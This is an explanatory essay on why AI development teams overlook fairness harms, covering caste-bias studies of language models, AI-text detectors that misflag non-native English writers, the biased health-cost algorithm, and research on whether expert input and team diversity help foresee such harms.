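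*ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models short stories about two people and asked questions the stories did not answer, such as which person was the criminal, so the correct reply was "unknown". The stories never named a group but included details that suggested one, such as wrinkles for old age or a *janeu*, a sacred thread, for a Brahmin. On a scale from 0 (no stereotyping) to 1 (complete stereotyping), the eight open-weight models averaged 0.60 for caste and 0.43 for social class. Gender had the lowest score of the six traits. When the prompt included five worked examples, the gender score fell to 0.01, but the caste score was still 0.23.

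Gender is also the trait that bias researchers have studied most, but the comparison can't establish that this attention reduced the bias. The caste questions came from a different question set than the others and may have been better at drawing out stereotypes.

In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) tested whether such bias affects advice about money. They asked nine models what salary, pay rise or price an Indian technology worker should expect, changing one detail about the person at a time. The gap between two answers is their difference divided by their average, so 900,000 and 1,100,000 rupees are 20% apart. The table gives the average gaps for five of the models for English prompts. The last column shows how consistently each model ranked the castes, from 0 (no consistent order) to 1 (the same order every time).

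| Model | Gap by caste | Gap by gender | Gap by city or village | Consistency of caste ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8% | 9% | 13% | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 11% | 15% | 0.27 |
| GPT 5.4 | 19% | 17% | 22% | 0.15 |
| GPT 5.4-mini | 29% | 31% | 31% | 0.15 |
| Sarvam 105B | 38% | 41% | 45% | 0.09 |

Caste gaps were about as large as gender gaps. For most models, the largest gaps were between people from cities and people from villages, a distinction that, like caste, rarely appears on Western lists. But these averages count every difference, whichever group it favours, so they include a lot of arbitrary variation. Sarvam 105B, which an Indian company developed, had the widest gaps, yet its ranking of castes was not significantly different from chance. Claude Opus 4.7 had much smaller gaps but favoured the same castes more consistently, which may be worse for people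 in the castes it ranks lowest.

In hiring, by contrast, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 résumés in *Can AI Judge You?* and found little or no bias against surnames from the castes that India's constitution protects. They describe the earlier Indian evidence as mixed. One study found that models shortlisted dominant-caste names more often, while another, which changed the names in interview transcripts, detected no significant effect. Surnames are also a fairly open signal of caste. The models that Vedula and colleagues tested mostly avoided stereotypes when a story named the group or used a personal name that pointed to it, but did much worse with indirect cues. Résumés that suggest caste through a home district or college might therefore produce different results.

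The effect of caste also depends on the role a model plays. *Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) had five families of models rate real matrimonial profiles, and they scored matches within a caste up to about 30% higher than matches between castes. The prompts told each model to judge as a bride or groom of a given caste, so a high rating may accurately predict what such a person would say. A matchmaking site that sorted profiles by these ratings would still steer people away from other castes.

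These results support the premise that the relevant groups depend on the task and the setting. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit with paired résumés modelled on American field experiments, found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-sounding names by 2.12 percentage points, while GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap by race or gender. A company that relied on that audit alone could pass it and learn nothing about bias involving caste or villages. But requiring every Indian product to be tested for bias against surnames would be too crude, since surnames seem to matter less in screening résumés than caste does in writing stories.

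### Detectors that accuse non-native writers

The usual lists of traits also leave out first language, which matters for AI-text detectors as well as essay scorers. A detector estimates whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Universities use detectors to look for cheating, so a false alarm can lead them to accuse an honest student.

Liang and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which describes the study, reports that the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of TOEFL essays as AI-written but were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders.

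The likely reason is that several detectors use *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text's words are according to a language model. If the model gives the *N* words of a text the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*). If every word has a probability of 1 in 20, for example, the perplexity is 20. Language models tend to produce likely words, so these detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine writing. People with a limited English vocabulary also tend to use likely words.

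Comparing TOEFL candidates with eighth-graders is a weak test by itself, because the two groups differ in age and wrote on different topics. Liang and colleagues therefore also changed the wording of the same essays. When ChatGPT simplified the American pupils' vocabulary to resemble that of a non-native speaker, the detectors' average false alarm rate rose from 5.19% to 56.65%. These alarms were arguably no longer entirely false, since ChatGPT had now written part of each essay. But ChatGPT's involvement can't explain why the detectors flagged fewer TOEFL essays after it made their vocabulary sound more native, whereas the change in vocabulary can explain both results.

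It is less certain whether the bias extends to other detectors. Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to universities, tested its own detector on a larger collection of longer texts and reported no such bias. Liang and colleagues had not tested that detector. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) judged the evidence insufficient at the time, but said the bias would not be surprising in detectors that use perplexity. *Style as a Confound* (2026) points out that subject matter, the conventions of a discipline or a writer's habits could also raise a detector's score. It compares original and edited versions of the same academic texts to keep the content and author constant.

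Which group a detector treats unfairly may even depend on the language. In *Different Time, Different Language* (2026), essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable (had higher entropy) than those by native speakers. A detector that relied on predictability would be more likely to accuse native speakers. An expert on English who advised a Czech university would have known that predictability mattered but expected the detector to be unfair to non-native speakers.

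Foreseeing the problem with English detectors required knowing both how language learners write and how perplexity works. *Style as a Confound* cites work from as early as 1995 on the simpler vocabulary and syntax of non-native writing, so this was known decades before ChatGPT. But a language teacher who had never heard of perplexity would have had no reason to worry about detectors, and an engineer who understood perplexity might not have known how learners write.

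### Knowing about a problem without being able to fix it

The premise that local people hold the knowledge is most plausible for things that nobody writes down. Vedula and colleagues checked their cues by asking annotators which group each cue suggested. For most traits they recruited 100 people worldwide, but for caste they used 10 people in India, because they expected few others to recognise the cues. Nair and colleagues had a bilingual speaker write their prompts in Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English common online. They also asked current employees of the companies in their scenarios whether the descriptions of performance sounded natural. Both teams already knew that caste mattered, but they needed local people to test for it well.

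A case from the interviews by Holstein and colleagues shows that developers can know which people a system fails and still lack the knowledge needed to fix it. A company had released an image-captioning system around the world. It recognised celebrities from some countries well but routinely misidentified major celebrities from others, and many customers complained. By then the developers knew which people the system failed and roughly why, which was that it had been trained on too few pictures of them. The obvious fix was to add more, but somebody had to check that the new pictures showed the right people, and nobody on the team knew all the faces.

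The team did not know about this problem until complaints arrived. It could not fix the problem even then, and trying to imagine possible harms would not have helped. Another team in the same interviews had a similar difficulty. An engineer who worked on automated essay scoring knew that the training data contained very few high-scoring essays by African American students, but wanted guidance on which schools to collect more from.

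This kind of knowledge can be fairly easy to get. Somebody who follows Taiwanese television could sort the photographs in an afternoon, and Holstein and colleagues suggest recruiting outsiders for such tasks as they come up. They also suggest that teams share test sets, so that each doesn't have to find its own expert. Finding help is harder when the team hasn't noticed the problem, because it doesn't know whom to ask.

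### Whether teams lack this knowledge

Nearly all the experts Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed described AI developers, including those in India, as very distant from the communities their systems affect. Several said Indian AI engineers are mostly men from privileged castes. A legal researcher complained that Indian engineers in Silicon Valley do not question the social structure they grew up in, while their white colleagues do not understand caste well enough to notice the harm. If that is right, a company can't assume an Indian employee will bring up caste.

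These are the impressions of outside critics, and they don't show how many teams lack someone with the relevant knowledge. Some teams clearly have such a person, since Holstein and colleagues list a domain expert among their interviewees from teams that work on language and speech. The premise that teams lack this knowledge seems most plausible for products sold worldwide, since no team can include someone from every place.

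A large company can also pay for knowledge that its staff lack. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* describes a set of test questions about Indian culture. Experts in India from 10 domains wrote difficult questions about their regions and specialities, along with criteria for grading the answers. This is a serious effort to use local knowledge, but it measures whether a model knows about India, and a model could answer every question about caste correctly and still associate Dalits with sewage work. An MIT Technology Review investigation, excerpted in the Living Library, found caste bias in OpenAI's GPT-5 and its video generator Sora. OpenAI's chief executive had called India the company's second-largest market when GPT-5 was launched.

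Knowledge in one part of a company also doesn't necessarily reach the people who need it. Sambasivan and her co-authors worked at Google when they published their warning about caste in 2021. Five years later, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) described a small audit of Google's Gemini and two other models. The auditors asked the models to polish an email introducing "Rohan Kamble, a Dalit researcher". Gemini kept the surname but deleted the word "Dalit". Claude sometimes made similar deletions, while Grok was more likely to keep the word. An editor who doesn't know that many Dalits choose this word as a political identity might consider the deletion an improvement.

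The people who tested Gemini may never have thought of this, or they may have known about caste and given it a low priority. The Center adds that India has no binding requirement to audit AI systems for caste bias, which makes the second explanation easier to believe. The argument is therefore too simple if it blames every missing test on a lack of knowledge. By 2026 any developer could read about caste bias in published research, though more detailed knowledge, such as which cues suggest caste and which edits cause offence, remains scarce.

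### When the experts' own measure hides the harm

People who know a field well may share its blind spots. In a well-known 2019 study in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Weerts and colleagues use this kind of system to illustrate allocation harm. The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted the future cost of each patient's care and treated high costs as a sign of great need.

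Cost was a common and convenient measure in the industry, since insurers record every payment and the programmes were partly meant to save money. But costs also depend on how much care people receive. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore gave them lower scores than equally sick white patients. Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic selection, Black patients had about 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

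A disaggregated evaluation by race could easily have missed this. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a team that compared its predictions with actual costs would have found nothing wrong. Race is on every checklist and was the right group to check here, but the team also needed to know that a dollar of spending does not represent the same amount of illness in both groups. Domain knowledge therefore matters for choosing the measure as well as the groups.

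Health care researchers had documented unequal access long before, so somebody could have objected to using cost as a measure, yet the practice remained widespread. Doctors decided whether to enrol patients with fairly high scores, but their decisions corrected only a small part of the disparity. The study's researchers contacted the manufacturer, and together they worked on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

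Experts may also know only part of their field. A doctor sees the patients who reach the clinic and may know little about those who can't afford to come. A teacher can say which mistakes Korean-speaking pupils often make, but may not know how those pupils feel when software corrects them. Sambasivan and colleagues acknowledge that expert interviews use experts as stand-ins for a wider community. Of their 36 interviewees, 25 were men, and the researchers say they all come from privileged class or caste backgrounds. Their study is among the best sources on caste and AI, but it draws mostly on people who work with the affected communities.

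### How AI teams use experts

Even the right expert can't help much if the team asks only narrow questions. *What Makes An Expert?* (2024), a review of how machine-learning researchers define and use experts, found that researchers sometimes do not specify the expertise and usually ask for only a limited part of what experts know. It calls this pattern *deskilling*. Experts often join a project after others have defined it, so they have little influence on its direction. *(Re)Defining Expertise in Machine Learning Development* (2023) warns against using only the knowledge that is easy to capture through data labeling. It recommends that teams record whose expertise they relied on and why, and count lived experience as expertise.

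The health-cost algorithm suggests why this matters. If a company had hired doctors to label medical records, they might have labelled them perfectly without learning that the system would predict costs. The harm came from the earlier decision to predict costs, and the labelling task would have given the doctors no reason to question it.

Both works concern machine-learning research, and commercial teams may behave differently. Narrow tasks are sometimes appropriate. Roy and colleagues had 15 domain experts review their job descriptions and check that the stronger résumés were stronger, which was what the experiment needed. A company that wants to find overlooked groups has to ask different questions, such as who will be missing from the data and what the chosen measure fails to capture. None of these studies compared the harms that teams listed with and without an expert, so the size of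 the benefit is unknown.

Experts may need help to answer such questions. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, followed experts, whose usual job was advising instructors, as they helped developers write criteria for judging a language model's output. The experts often struggled because they knew little about AI. The developers used a second language model as the judge, and the experts began to understand its role fully only when they saw sample scores with its explanations. A team that wants to know whose writing its detector will flag may therefore learn more from a language teacher by showing her 20 flagged essays than by asking her to list possible harms.

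## Does a more diverse team foresee more?

Hiring people from the groups that software tends to fail would be a more lasting remedy than bringing in a language teacher who looks over 20 flagged essays and leaves afterwards. The engineer on the essay-scoring team who grew up speaking Korean is an example. The argument for having her there has four premises: people who have experienced a disadvantage know things about it that others don't, they bring this knowledge to work, they tell their colleagues, and the team then changes its tests or its product. If any of these is false, her presence won't protect non-native writers, although there may be other good reasons to hire her, such as fair access to well-paid work.

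Philosophers have mostly debated whether experience gives knowledge, and psychologists have tested whether people share what only they know. Few researchers have studied whether more diverse teams of AI developers foresee more unfair treatment.

### Why experience might give knowledge

Standpoint theory is the main philosophical source for the idea that disadvantaged people can see what others miss. It grew out of feminist thought in the 1970s and borrowed from Hegel, who argued that slavery is easier to understand from the slave's position than from the master's. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* lists three central claims: what people know depends on their social position, marginalised groups are better placed to notice some things and ask some questions, and research, especially on power, should begin with their lives. It illustrates the first claim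 with Terri Elliot's example of a building where one person sees an entrance and a wheelchair user sees stairs and no ramp.

Disadvantaged people also have to learn how more powerful people live, but the reverse is seldom necessary. The Māori of New Zealand had to learn English to get by under colonial rule, whereas the colonisers could manage without learning Māori. Similarly, an engineer who learned English as a second language knows how native speakers write and what mistakes learners make, while her native-speaking colleagues may not know about those mistakes.

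The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described a related advantage in *Learning from the Outsider Within* (1986). Black women who worked as servants in white American households saw the families up close but never belonged to them. Collins argued that Black women in sociology had a similar position, which helped them notice facts that the discipline left out or distorted. When white feminists generalised about "women", for example, Black feminists asked which women they meant. A team has to ask much the same question before a disaggregated evaluation.

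Ordinary checking may not make up for a lack of such people. Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, pointed out that repeating an experiment can reveal values and interests on which scientists differ, because these produce different results, but not assumptions that they all share. The same could happen when engineers review one another's work. If the reviewer also assumes that the writers are native speakers, she will approve a test set that contains nobody else.

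However, these philosophers' claims are too weak to support the argument for hiring. Harding says that research must start from marginalised lives to maximise objectivity, but that this is not enough. In her view, starting there gives researchers their questions, but they often have to look elsewhere for the answers. The researcher does not have to belong to the group either. Hegel was not a slave, and Marx did not do the factory labour from which he started his theory. By this reasoning, a native speaker could start from the lives of non-native writers, for instance by consulting some of them.

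Standpoint theorists also deny that social position automatically gives people insight. They distinguish a *perspective*, which people have because of that position, from a *standpoint*, which a group achieves through shared political struggle. Collins adds that the outlines of Black women's standpoint may not be clear to Black women themselves. The Korean-speaking engineer may have received low marks for English essays for years without suspecting a pattern that software could repeat.

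Members of the same group also differ from one another. Collins expects Black women to differ by class, region, age and sexual orientation. Harding writes that there is no typical woman's life and that women's lives are in some respects opposed to one another. Similarly, a Korean speaker may know little about the mistakes Arabic speakers make.

The premise that experience gives knowledge is therefore most plausible for obstacles that people meet directly, like the stairs, and weaker for harms that show up only in a comparison. A pupil who gets a low grade on an essay can't tell from the grade whether a native speaker would have received a higher one for equally good work. With the health-cost algorithm, many Black patients probably knew that care was hard to get, but they could not have learned from their own treatment that software was using cost as a measure of need.

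### Who gets into the room

People who have the relevant experience may never be hired. The philosopher Olúfémi Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, accepts the basic claims of standpoint theory but criticises a common way of applying them, which is to defer to whoever in the room belongs to the affected group. A white journalist once offered him a story she had abandoned because she did not know what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he is a professor and did not grow up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. He thinks that if he had, the two would probably never have spoken.

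His general point is that people often reach influential positions because of the things that set them apart from those they are then asked to represent. American immigration law favoured skilled workers like his parents, which helped him into advanced classes at school and later into university. By his figures, about 112,000 Nigerian-Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day.

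The same selection would affect the essay-scoring team. An engineer who learned English as a second language had to know it well enough to pass the company's interviews, so the software might give her essays high marks. The pupils it treats unfairly may be those whose English would not have been good enough to pass those interviews. Similarly, hiring more Indian engineers may add nobody who has experienced caste discrimination if most of them come from privileged castes, as Sambasivan and colleagues heard.

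Táíwò accepts that the person others defer to may well know more than anybody else present, but he wants institutions to reach people who are absent. His example is Flint, Michigan, which changed its water source in 2014. Within a month, residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and smelled alarming. The state's environmental department, which had 50 trained scientists, insisted that the water was safe. Residents then worked with outside scientists, handed out sampling kits and showed that the official report was wrong. Their experience had made them suspicious, but they needed laboratories to prove that the water was unsafe. The emergency manager who oversaw the change was African American, like many of the people it poisoned.

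Counts of who works in AI give only a rough idea of who is missing. The World Economic Forum's 2023 report on the global gender gap put women at about 30% of people working in AI. Interface, a think tank in Berlin, put their share at 22% in 2024, and at less than 14% among senior executives. The two organisations define AI work differently, so the lower figure doesn't indicate a decline. Such counts seldom include first language, caste or disability. A team could also have equal numbers of men and women who all went to the same few universities.

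### How much one person can add

Simple arithmetic on an invented example shows what a team could gain if the premises were true. An essay scorer could cause 20 harms. Ten are visible to anyone, and each team member has a 0.4 chance of listing any one of them. The other ten affect non-native English speakers. A team member who learned English as a second language has a 0.4 chance of listing each of these, and a native speaker has a 0.05 chance.

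If one person lists a harm with probability *p*, she misses it with probability 1 − *p*. If *n* people write their lists independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one person lists it is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

A team of five native speakers has a 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92 chance of finding each ordinary harm and a 1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23 chance of finding each special one. Replacing one of the five with a non-native speaker raises the chance for each special harm to 1 − (0.95⁴ × 0.6) = 0.51. Multiplying these chances by the number of harms of each kind gives the average number that each team would find. The columns are rounded separately.

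| Team | Ordinary harms found (of 10) | Special harms found (of 10) | Total (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five native speakers | 9.2 | 2.3 | 11.5 |
| Ten native speakers | 9.9 | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| Four native speakers and one non-native speaker | 9.2 | 5.1 | 14.3 |
| The same mixed team, if each special harm affects a different group | 9.2 | 2.5 | 11.8 |

Replacing one person helps slightly more than doubling the team's size, but this assumes that all ten special harms affect the new member's group. In the last row, each harm affects a different group, such as deaf pupils, pupils from villages or members of oppressed castes. The new member then has relevant experience of only one harm, and the team foresees 0.3 more harms on average. A team would need ten such members to cover all ten groups, but most of the teams in the interviews by Boufaied and colleagues had only four to twelve people.

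The formula assumes that people miss things independently. People with similar backgrounds probably overlook the same harms, in which case ten native speakers would find fewer than 14, and the replacement would look better by comparison. But if news reports had raised the native speakers' chance of thinking of a special harm from 0.05 to 0.2, five of them would find 15.9 harms and the mixed team 16.8, a gain of less than one. The calculation also assumes that people report everything they think of. If the new member reported only half of the special harms she noticed, the mixed team's total would fall from 14.3 to 12.7.

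Supporters of diverse teams often cite a theorem that the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, problem solvers search for the best of a finite number of solutions. Each type of solver searches by a fixed method until it reaches a solution it can't improve. In a group, the next solver continues from there, and the group stops when no member can find anything better.

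Hong and Page assume that solvers never move to a worse solution and that one type of solver has the highest average performance. They also assume that no type always finds the best solution alone, but that any solution except the best can be improved by at least one type. They draw a pool of solvers at random from these types. They prove that, with probability 1, there are a pool size and a smaller group size for which a random group outperforms a group of the pool's best individual performers. A large enough pool contains so many copies of the best type that the top performers are all copies of it, and they all get stuck at the same points. A large enough random group contains every type, so some member can always improve the solution until the group reaches the best one.

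The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues that Hong and Page's result shows much less than it appears to. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, she quotes their summary of it, "diversity trumps ability", and calls their arguments "fundamentally flawed". Their model assumes that the diverse group always has somebody who can make progress, and it fills the other group with copies of a solver that sometimes fails. The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) makes a similar criticism. It gives the two groups different properties and proves an opposite theorem, in which the group chosen for ability does better.

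The model's mechanism may still be real. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* describes Hong and Page's simulation, in which solvers moved clockwise around a ring of possible solutions. Each solver had its own rule for which points to check, and varied teams of middling solvers could outperform more uniform teams of top ones. According to *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, random groups search more variously than experts under certain conditions, which include a problem with many places to get stuck and many possible search methods.

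Neither condition concerns gender or ethnicity. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* notes that the model is about differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions, and warns that confusing different concepts of diversity leads to unjustified conclusions. Men and women who took the same engineering course might search for solutions in the same way. The solvers in the model also agree about which solutions are better, whereas the Korean-speaking engineer may have to persuade her colleagues that the harm she foresees is real.

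### Whether people say what only they know

Team members may not share their knowledge, even when nobody discourages them. Psychologists study this with *hidden profiles*, tasks in which each member of a group has only some of the facts and the group can identify the best option only by combining them. Suppose four colleagues must decide whether to release a product. All four know the same three reasons to release it, and each knows a different reason to wait. Each person therefore knows three reasons to release and one to wait, but together they have three reasons to release and four to wait.

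Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first such experiment in 1985. Groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the candidate with the strongest overall record. When the researchers divided the information so that many of the facts in this candidate's favour were each given to only one member, fewer than a quarter of the groups chose that candidate.

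The formula from the previous example explains part of the result, and Stasser and Titus used it to model discussions. Suppose each person who knows a fact has a 0.3 chance of mentioning it. A fact that all four people know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76, while a fact that only one person knows comes up with probability 0.3. Shared facts therefore come up more often even if nobody is shy or trying to suppress anything.

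In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles. Groups mentioned far more shared facts than unshared ones, a difference of about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information. Groups that mentioned more of their unshared facts made better decisions. Whether groups talked face to face or through computers made no difference.

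Sharing could be easier when a team lists harms than in these tasks, because a single mention puts a harm on the list and the group doesn't have to agree on a winner. The Korean-speaking engineer has also known her facts for years, whereas the students had read theirs only minutes earlier and had no personal stake in them. But if she speaks up, she may have to reveal something about herself, and colleagues could think she is asking for special treatment. The fear of being judged, which reduced output in Diehl and Stroebe's brainstorming experiments, could therefore keep her quiet.

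She may also have learned to think like her colleagues. Collins describes how newcomers to a profession become insiders by gradually adopting its worldview, and argues that Black women often find this difficult because that worldview devalues them. An engineer who completely adopts her company's outlook may be promoted and stop asking the questions that made her useful as an outsider.

A warning can fail to change a decision even after everyone has heard it. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in 2003 that people who had formed a preference from incomplete information often kept it after receiving all the facts, and judged the facts that supported it more favourably than those that didn't. A manager who has already decided that the essay scorer is ready could discount the engineer's concern in the same way.

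In later experiments by Stasser and others, groups mentioned more unshared facts when every member knew who was the expert on each subject. A company could announce that one engineer will examine how the scorer treats non-native writers, which would give her a reason to speak. But the announcement would also make it easy for everyone else to stop thinking about those writers. Táíwò warns that deferring to one person can become an excuse for giving up one's own responsibility. Having everyone write a list before the meeting avoids this problem.

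### An experiment with 400 engineers

The largest experiment on the question found little evidence that a programmer's background affects bias. In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) asked about 400 engineers to write a program that predicts people's scores on a mathematics test from the biographical details in a job application. Most were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a university, where the task was graded homework. Another 60 were freelancers with almost four years of experience on average. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew, for a total of 8.2 million predictions.

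The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received training data with realistic gaps in who had been sampled. The second received data without them. The third received the flawed data and a non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for such gaps. To measure discrimination, the researchers also had the programs evaluate pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

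Flawed data caused most of the bias. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that programs written by women or members of minorities were less biased, or that engineers who scored low on a psychological test of implicit bias about gender and careers did any better.

This result is more informative about gender than about race. Women made up 29% of the sample, or more than 100 people. Only about 5% were Black or Latino, roughly 20 people across four conditions, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference by race. The sample was 52% East Asian, 28% white and 15% Indian, and Cowgill and colleagues describe it as slightly more diverse than American software engineers overall.

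Engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, particularly when they shared a gender. Two men were more likely to make the same kinds of mistakes than a man and a woman, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions improved performance more than averaging two men's.

The benefit follows from a standard formula. If two programs have random errors with the same variance *v* and a correlation of *r*, the error of their average has a variance of *v*(1 + *r*)/2. At a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), averaging reduces the variance by only 10%, compared with 40% at a correlation of 0.2. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that both programs share. If both underestimate women's scores by five points, so does their average. A mixed pair's predictions can therefore be more accurate without being fairer.

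VentureBeat's article on the same 400 engineers, *Columbia researchers find white men are the worst at reducing AI bias*, gave a different impression of the study. Its headline may reflect the finding that men's errors tend to coincide. Because of this overlap, combining one man's program with another's could bring little improvement, even if neither program was more biased than a woman's.

The results for the other interventions were mixed too. The simple reminder made the programs more accurate, mainly by reducing random variation, but it hardly reduced bias. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most didn't follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Better data helped considerably, and a third of the benefit came from engineers working harder when they had it. If an employer can do only one, this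 evidence favors changing the data over changing the engineers.

The experiment tests only part of the argument for diverse teams. Noticing that the training data leave some people out is a kind of foresight. But the engineers worked alone, and the researchers formed the "teams" afterwards by combining their predictions, so nobody could warn a colleague. The task also told everyone what to predict, so a woman who would have questioned the use of the test in hiring had no opportunity to do so.

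### Studies of teams that talk

A later experiment let participants talk to each other. In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) asked 27 pairs of software engineering students to set priorities for a fictional bank's loan-approval AI system. Each pair discussed 24 proposed features and rated them from 1 (do not implement) to 4 (high priority). Eight features promoted fairness, eight risked unfairness and eight were neutral. One of the risky features singled out applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny.

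The researchers paired the students at random and asked about their backgrounds only afterwards. They compared the 13 pairs that had at least one LGBTQIA+ member with the 14 in which both students were heterosexual. The table gives the average number of features per pair.

| Decision | Out of | Pairs with an LGBTQIA+ member | Heterosexual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave top priority to a feature that promoted fairness | 8 | 1.69 | 2.21 |
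| Rejected a feature that risked unfairness | 8 | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Both combined ("pro-fairness score") | 16 | 6.92 | 6.50 |
| Made the opposite, unfair choice (as reported) | 16 | 2.15 | 2.29 |

Heterosexual pairs and pairs with an LGBTQIA+ member differed overall by only 0.42 features out of 16, although the paper's title says that diversity promotes fairness. The heterosexual pairs gave top priority to more of the features that promoted fairness, while the pairs with an LGBTQIA+ member rejected more of the risky ones. Magalhães and colleagues ran no statistical test because the sample was small, and they describe the numbers as trends that do not generalise to other populations. With so few pairs, chance could easily account for the overall difference.

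The advantage in rejecting risky features is also less clear than it looks, because both kinds of pair approved about the same number of them. Heterosexual pairs more often gave these features a middle rating of 2 or 3 (2.29 times per pair, compared with 1.31). Subtracting the rejections and middle ratings from the eight risky features leaves those given top priority, an average of 1.46 for pairs with an LGBTQIA+ member and 1.42 for heterosexual pairs. The same subtraction gives totals of 2.23 and 2.21 unfair choices per pair, not the reported 2.15 and 2.29. The discrepancy is one rating in each group, but it reverses which group made more unfair choices.

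The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers also recorded gender, race, disability and other traits, and chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation after the task because it divided them into groups of similar size. A "non-diverse" pair could therefore be a Black woman and a disabled man, and a "diverse" pair could be two gay men with nearly identical backgrounds. The students' written explanations did differ. Pairs with an LGBTQIA+ member wrote more about inclusion, and heterosexual pairs wrote more about balancing profit with social concerns, although four heterosexual pairs declined to comment. But every pair worked from a finished list of features, so the experiment shows how students judged risks that others had written down, not whether they would have thought of those risks themselves.

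People who work on real products report larger benefits. In *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (de Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes, 2026), 25 professionals at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal described how the make-up of their teams affected bias. The four projects, the number of participants and the dates match those of the "bias smells" study, so the two papers probably draw on the same interviews and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

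The most specific accounts come from the project on sign-language translation. One participant said that having a deaf person on the project "completely changed the way we worked". Another recalled that having a deaf colleague led the team to reconsider its assumptions about how people would interact with the system. In these cases, colleagues learned from someone with relevant experience and the design changed, which fits the argument. However, the team had already thought of deaf people because they were the product's intended users, and the deaf colleague helped the team see what could go wrong for them.

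Another team revised a set of images to include people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches on the skin. Most lists of demographic traits omit vitiligo, so it is closer to a true blind spot. But de Souza Santos and colleagues present the case as an example of varied expertise and do not say that anyone on the team had vitiligo. A dermatologist, or an engineer who had read about the condition, might have suggested the same change.

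Many of the other statements are predictions. One participant said that an all-white team "might" lack someone sensitive enough to notice racial bias, and another said that teams without diversity are more likely to build biased systems. These opinions are reasonable, but they don't describe a harm that a particular person foresaw. No participant mentioned any negative effects of diversity, although earlier research has linked it to conflict and communication difficulties. The researchers suggest that participants may have given socially desirable answers because they knew they were not anonymous, and that the subject of reducing bias may have encouraged answers favourable to diversity.

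The participants were also not very varied: 20 of the 25 were white, 16 were men and two had a disability. Their best examples come from projects where the relevant experience was easy to identify in advance, since a company building a sign-language translator knows it should involve deaf people. A company building an essay scorer would have to realise that first language matters before it could look for an engineer with the relevant experience.

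## Little experience with fairness, and little reason to look

A team may overlook first language because it does not know what unfairness can look like, or because it has little reason to look for it. These two explanations call for different remedies, though people often merge them. Training can help engineers who lack knowledge, but it does much less for those who get no time, budget or credit for applying what they learn.

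The usual vocabulary adds to the confusion. *That's important, but* (Do, Pang and colleagues, 2023) explains that the sociologist Robert Merton wrote in 1936 about "unanticipated" consequences, while most researchers now speak of "unintended" ones. The newer term also covers harms that somebody foresaw and accepted, and critics complain that it lets people escape responsibility for them. If a company says it never intended to mark down non-native speakers, we still don't know whether anyone there had considered them.

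### What experience adds

Someone who has worked on fairness can draw on past cases. If she knows how the health-cost algorithm went wrong, she may ask whether the next system's target means the same thing for every group. She can also name several kinds of harm, so she is less likely to stop after checking who gets a loan or a university place. And she distrusts averages because she has seen systems with good overall results do badly for some groups.

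People with and without experience in fairness can interpret the same data differently. Noritsyna (2022), in *Surfacing Differences in Practices When Building Fair Machine Learning Systems*, analysed interviews in which 30 machine-learning practitioners explored medical data. Of those who had never used a fairness toolkit, 80% mentioned missing values or uneven distributions, but most of them saw these as noise that could make the model less accurate. In a hospital, a missing value could also mean that a patient couldn't afford the test. About half of the participants who had never used a toolkit checked which columns were correlated, mainly to make the dataset smaller. Participants who worked on fairness said that the same table of correlations could help them find underrepresented groups.

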